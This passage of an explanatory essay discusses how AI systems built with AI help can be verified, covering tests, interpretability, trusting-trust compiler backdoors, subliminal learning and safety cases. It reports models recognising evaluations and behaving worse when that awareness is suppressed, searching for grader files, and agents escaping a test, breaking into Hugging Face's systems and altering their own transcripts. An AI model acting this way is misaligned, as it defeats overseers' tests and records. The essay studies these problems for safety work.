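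There is less evidence on whether people end up understanding more. *Decompiling the Synergy*, a study of people who reverse-engineer software with language models, argues that earlier research tested the models in isolation and so couldn't measure how much they help the person. Shen and Tamkin's results are slightly encouraging, since participants who asked for explanations did about as well on the quiz as the group without AI, or better. But they were asking about a well-documented public library, so the explanations they needed were probably easy ones. An agent explaining a company's private code may have no documentation to rely on.

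Researchers could test such explanations by giving programmers an AI-written account of a function without its code, asking them to predict the function's output for new inputs, and comparing their predictions with the actual output. The packing rule's "penalize large bins" comment would fail this test because its readers would predict the wrong bin.

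## Verifying AI systems whose parts were designed by AI

An AI system combines many of the artifacts from the earlier cases. A chip runs kernels, training code calls the kernels, and a training algorithm sets the weights of a network with a chosen architecture. AI now helps design all these layers. Engineers can check the lower layers against precise specifications, but the checks become weaker closer to the weights, because nobody can write down everything a trained network should and shouldn't do.

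### From the chip to the weights

| Layer | Specification | Main checks | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Description of its logic | Equivalence checking and the rest of sign-off | Errors in the description |
| Kernels | Reference version of each operation | Proofs, or tests within a tolerance | Rounding, overflow, errors in the reference |
| Training code | Exact for some functions, missing for the whole | Tests and code review | Wrong data, wrong rewards |
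| Architecture | A few exact properties | Analysis of the equations, trial training | What a network will learn |
| Training algorithm | Reduce the training error | Convergence proofs, trial training | Which low-error network it finds |
| Trained weights | No complete one | Tests, interpretability tools | Behaviour in untested situations |

Chips and kernels are the easiest to check because a computer can compare each with a reference. Training code is the first layer without a specification for the whole. Some of its functions do have one. The function that calculates gradients, for example, should agree with a direct measurement, in which an engineer moves one weight *w* up and down by a small amount *h* and sees how much the error *L* changes:

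gradient ≈ (*L*(*w* + *h*) − *L*(*w* − *h*)) / 2*h*

If *L* is *w*² and *w* is 3, then *h* = 0.01 gives (9.0601 − 8.9401) / 0.02 = 6, the correct derivative. A faulty function that returned 12 would fail this test. But no formula determines which documents belong in the training data or which answers deserve a reward. A program with a mistake there can run without errors and still train the wrong network. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that language models are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale. This will help most with functions that already have a specification. Someone still has to review the rest, and He and colleagues found that human review is already falling behind.

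An architecture can have a few properties that hold exactly. For example, a network that learns to predict the next token must not have access to later tokens, or it could copy the answer during training. An engineer can change the last token of a text and confirm that no earlier output changes, or prove from the equations that this holds for every text. Neither check shows how well a network with that architecture will learn.

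Proofs about training algorithms such as Lion concern how quickly training progresses. Many different sets of weights can fit the training data equally well but behave differently on new inputs, so a proof that an algorithm reaches a low training error doesn't establish how the trained model will behave.

If all these checks succeeded, the computer would do exactly the arithmetic that the weights define, even if the network were harmful. The developer can read every weight and repeat every multiplication, but verifying the network also requires a precise statement of what its outputs should be. An instruction like "Don't help anyone cause serious harm" can't be checked the way "Return the sum of these two numbers" can, unless someone defines help and harm for every possible conversation. The developer also can't test every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible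 ten-token prompts.

### Tests that a model recognises

A sample of tests can still limit how often a model is likely to misbehave, provided the tests resemble real use. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of situations, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model with a failure rate of 3 per cent has about a 4.8 per cent chance of passing 100 independent tests. A perfect result on 100 tests therefore makes a failure rate above 3 per cent unlikely. A model with a failure rate of 1 per cent would pass all 100 more than a third of the time.

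Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out how much such estimates depend on conditions staying the same. A self-driving car might cover a million miles safely, but that record would no longer be a good guide if other drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars. A language model may also behave differently in a test than in real use if it recognises the test.

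*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave the model 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into harmful actions. It took no harmful actions, but in more than 80 per cent of the scenarios it wrote that it suspected a test. The researchers then searched its activations, the numbers a network calculates as it processes a text, for patterns linked to this suspicion. One pattern was simply the difference between the activations for a sentence introducing a fictional scenario and those for a sentence introducing a real one.

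When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned tests less often. With some patterns suppressed, it also took the harmful action in up to 8 or 9 per cent of cases, though the rate was between 0 and 5 per cent in most settings. Suppressing random patterns had neither effect. The original result of 0 out of 100 would normally almost rule out a rate of 8 per cent, but it applied only to a model that was able to recognise the test.

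The altered model isn't the one people use, so 8 per cent is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in practice. Even at its worst, the altered model misbehaved no more often than its unaltered predecessor, whose rate was about 11 per cent. Anthropic's researchers think recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and that it was not hiding bad intentions. That explanation is less alarming, but it still means the model might behave worse when nothing reminds it of its principles than it did in the tests.

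Later models have become less likely to mention their suspicions that they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* gives figures from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which included tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but it said so in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. The 80 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the model mistakes real use for a test. A model that always suspected a test would score 100 per cent, and it might behave well in real use too.

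Developers can try to make tests more realistic, but training also gives models practice at working out how people will grade them. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models' awareness of being tested rose from 1–2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in some experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. During tests, models searched for files with names like "grader.py". Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo Research (2026) expects this awareness to become harder to detect, because more capable models should be better at hiding it.

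### What people can read in the weights

Interpretability researchers look inside the network for evidence that doesn't depend on what it writes. Anthropic's team originally wanted to break whole networks down into functional parts. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months. Explaining networks completely has proved difficult, while tools that translate a network's activations into text are working better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues, describes a similar shift away from complete explanations that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made by December 2025.

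Part of Lindsey's reason is that people can learn less from a model's written reasoning than they used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The older approach produces a lot to interpret, even for a short conversation. A sparse autoencoder, one standard tool, represents the activations for each token as a combination of a small number of features from a long learned list. A feature might respond to arithmetic or to signs of distress. If 100 features are active for each token, a 500-token answer has 50,000 feature activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce this number by averaging the activations over the whole answer before applying the autoencoder, which would leave only 100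 in this example.

In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The strongest features from the standard tool concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest from the averaged version concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a conversation turn 77 per cent of the time. But the averaged features identified the right turn out of ten only 74 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the standard features. Averaging makes the description easier to use by discarding detail, some of which a monitor might need.

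*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for translating activations directly into sentences. One copy of the model under study learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Rebuilding is difficult if the description leaves out most of the information, so descriptions should become more informative during training, and the paper's measurements confirm that they did.

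The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true when read as ordinary English. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which "the user is a doctor" means something else, and the second copy would still rebuild the activation correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't explicitly encourage faithful explanations, so they checked important findings with other methods. When they applied the tool to Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. AI auditors with the tool also did better than those without it at investigating a model that researchers had trained to misbehave.

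Some researchers think the older goal is more achievable than it appears. Cammarata, who works for the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread early evidence that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's signal) had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata says the exact shares depend on what counts as one job. In 2023, OpenAI researchers using an automated method could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons they examined.

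Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of this kind, so even 2 per cent is more than 30,000, and a rare harmful behaviour could depend on a few of them. Knowing what each neuron responds to also does not explain how millions of them together produce an answer. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to Goodfire that people originally wanted interpretability to explain and anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. A label based on ordinary text may fail in those situations. Henry mentions a neuron in BERT, an older language model, that seemed to encode one simple concept until researchers tried a different dataset.

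Neurons are already useful for some checks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. They also examined "unlearning", training that is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead. The models did badly on questions about it, so a developer who relied on test scores alone would have concluded that it was gone. For detecting harmful text, however, neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

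Large language models are only partly interpretable. Researchers can sometimes explain why a model took a particular action, and they can find some problems that tests miss. They can't yet rule out a harmful behaviour by examining a new model's weights.

### Ken Thompson's compiler

AI's role in building AI adds a further problem, because a fault in one tool can affect everything people make with it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an extreme case in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. (Adrian Thompson, who evolved the tone circuit, is a different person.)

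Thompson's example was a compiler that adds a back door whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice the extra lines, so he added a second trick that makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both tricks into the new compiler. He could then delete both tricks from the source. Compiling the clean source with the altered compiler would still produce a compiler that contained them, and no one could find them by reading the source. Thompson noted that someone could hide the same kind of trick in other tools, and even in a chip's low-level instructions.

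David A. Wheeler later developed a way to detect this, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose *A* is the suspect compiler and *S* is its source code. An engineer first compiles *S* with an unrelated compiler, *T*. The result, *B*, will contain different machine instructions from *A*, because *T* translates code differently, but it should behave as *S* specifies. The engineer then uses *B* to compile *S* again. This second result should match *A* byte for byte, because both were made by compiling *S* with a compiler that behaves as *S* specifies. If *A* contains a trick that isn't in *S*, the bytes will differ, unless *T* contains the same trick.

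The method works only if compiling the same source always gives the same result. *T* can be slow and produce inefficient programs, as long as it translates *S* correctly. Wheeler demonstrated the method on GCC, a widely used compiler, using Intel's compiler as the independent one. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, which makes the source worth reading. People still have to read it to find out whether it is safe.

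### When models help to build their successors

Wheeler's answer carries over well to the lower layers. If a model writes a kernel or edits a circuit, engineers can check the result with a proof checker or equivalence checker that the model did not help write. They lose much of this protection if the same model also writes the specification, because an error it made in both could go unnoticed.

Trained weights usually can't be verified by repeating the training and comparing the results byte for byte. Rounding errors depend on the order of operations and grow over a long training run, so two runs with the same code and data on different chips would probably end with different weights even if nobody had tampered with either. A developer could fix the order of every operation, but would then have to pay for a second training run and reproduce the same rounding on independent hardware.

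Even an exact match would achieve less for a neural network than for a compiler. The nearest thing a network has to source code is its training data and training program. Nobody can read trillions of words of training data and work out what a network will learn from them, the way an expert can work out what a compiler will do by reading its source.

Training data can pass on a trait that a person reading the data would not notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, even though the lists never mentioned them. The effect appeared mainly when both models had started from the same base model. As in Thompson's trick, the trait passes from one generation to the next without appearing in anything a person would read. Developers could reduce the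 risk by using training data from an unrelated model. Shone and Dunlap included models with traits acquired this way among those they audited.

Independence is harder to establish for models than for compilers. Competing companies train on much of the same public text, including text that other models wrote, so two models from different companies may share a blind spot. The tools for checking models are often related to the models too. For example, the models that translate Claude's activations into words start as copies of Claude. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from its models. Such a review can find honest mistakes, but it provides little protection against a fault that the reviewer shares.

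Outside evaluators offer another kind of independence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes bringing in Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. How much this independence helps depends on what the evaluators can examine. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, but most of their evidence came from the agents under investigation. According to Henry, they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' writing and could not query the main model. The agents had looked into how to alter those transcripts, and METR found that they had made small changes to parts of roughly 7 per cent of the ones it evaluated.

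### Formal guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to come with a mathematical guarantee of safety. In their approach, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If a full proof isn't possible, the verifier can calculate an upper limit on the probability of harm.

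Suppose an AI system controls the heating in a room that must stay below 26°C. In the world model, the temperature rises by at most 0.5 degrees a minute with the heating on and doesn't rise with it off. A simple switch measures the temperature every minute and turns the heating off at 25°C or above. If the heating stays on after a check, the room was below 25°C, so a minute later it is below 25.5°C. This proof holds whatever the AI system decides, as long as it can't override the switch, so nobody has to understand the system's weights.

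To support their approach, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later helped reduce the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. They also note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. These examples support the case for theory, but bridge engineers could understand materials and loads without predicting how millions of people would use language.

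Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies only to a model of the physical world. In the heating example, strong sunlight can warm the room past 26°C while the heating is off, even though every step of the proof is valid. An engineer can easily add sunlight to that model, but a world model for a general-purpose assistant would have to cover whatever its users might do with its advice. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every effect relevant to safety, and they accept that words such as "harm" are hard to define formally. They suggest using several specifications, or learning them. A learned specification could be hard to interpret, which would move part of the problem from the AI system to the specification used to judge it.

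The approach looks most promising for systems with a narrow task and measurable limits. AI may also write the proofs more cheaply than people expected in 2024, but that doesn't help anyone decide what to prove.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. Because a safety case can combine proofs, tests and interpretability findings, developers can write one for a system they don't fully understand. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model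 moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft because each new level of capability brings new complexity. An aircraft's safety case can draw on long experience with similar parts, but a new model may be able to do things that no earlier model could.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* is an example of such an argument. One of its main claims is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four weaker claims support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how Anthropic trained these models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Each supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

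Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose each of four checks would miss a dangerous model one time in five. If their errors were unrelated, all four would miss it only once in 625 times (5 × 5 × 5 × 5). But if the model passed all four for the same reason, such as recognising tests, they could all miss it as often as one time in five. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Experience with earlier models also came partly from testing them, so the four claims are unlikely to be fully independent.

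The developer usually writes the safety case and has a financial interest in its conclusion. A safety case still has an advantage over a list of test scores, because it makes the reasoning explicit and gives outsiders specific claims to challenge.

### Designing systems to be legible

Developers could instead limit what a search may produce, requiring training algorithms to be short formulas, scheduling rules to be code, and chip edits to be ordinary Verilog. Google found that its readable scheduling rule also outperformed a neural network, so the restriction need not reduce performance. But short code can still be hard to understand, and researchers needed experiments to explain the three-line packing rule c14. A more serious problem is that developers can't yet apply this restriction to the weights of a large language model, because nobody has written a readable program that can do what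 such a model does.

Choosing a different architecture might make the weights easier to read. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, were easy to interpret. Later architectural improvements raised the share in that layer to between 99 and 100 per cent, with no change to the network's size or training data. Engineers had developed these improvements to help deep layers learn, and the gain in interpretability was a side effect. An architecture search could reward interpretability deliberately, although the evaluator would need a measure of it that the search couldn't easily exploit.

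Training can also reward a model for producing answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards for solutions that the verifier accepted. In its "helpful" role those solutions had to be correct, and in its "sneaky" role they had to be wrong. The researchers alternated between training the two models, so the verifier learned from the errors that had fooled it.

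As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the same training can also produce more convincing mistakes. Training for clarity also limited the helpful prover's accuracy, which improved only about half as much as that of a model trained purely to get the right answer. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax. Training a second model to translate the solutions avoids it.

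Both methods require problems with known answers, but developers don't have answers to most of the questions they want a more capable model to settle. In the translation method, the explanation also comes from a different system than the one that found the answer. A reader can check that each step of the translated solution is valid, but can't assume that the first model followed those steps.
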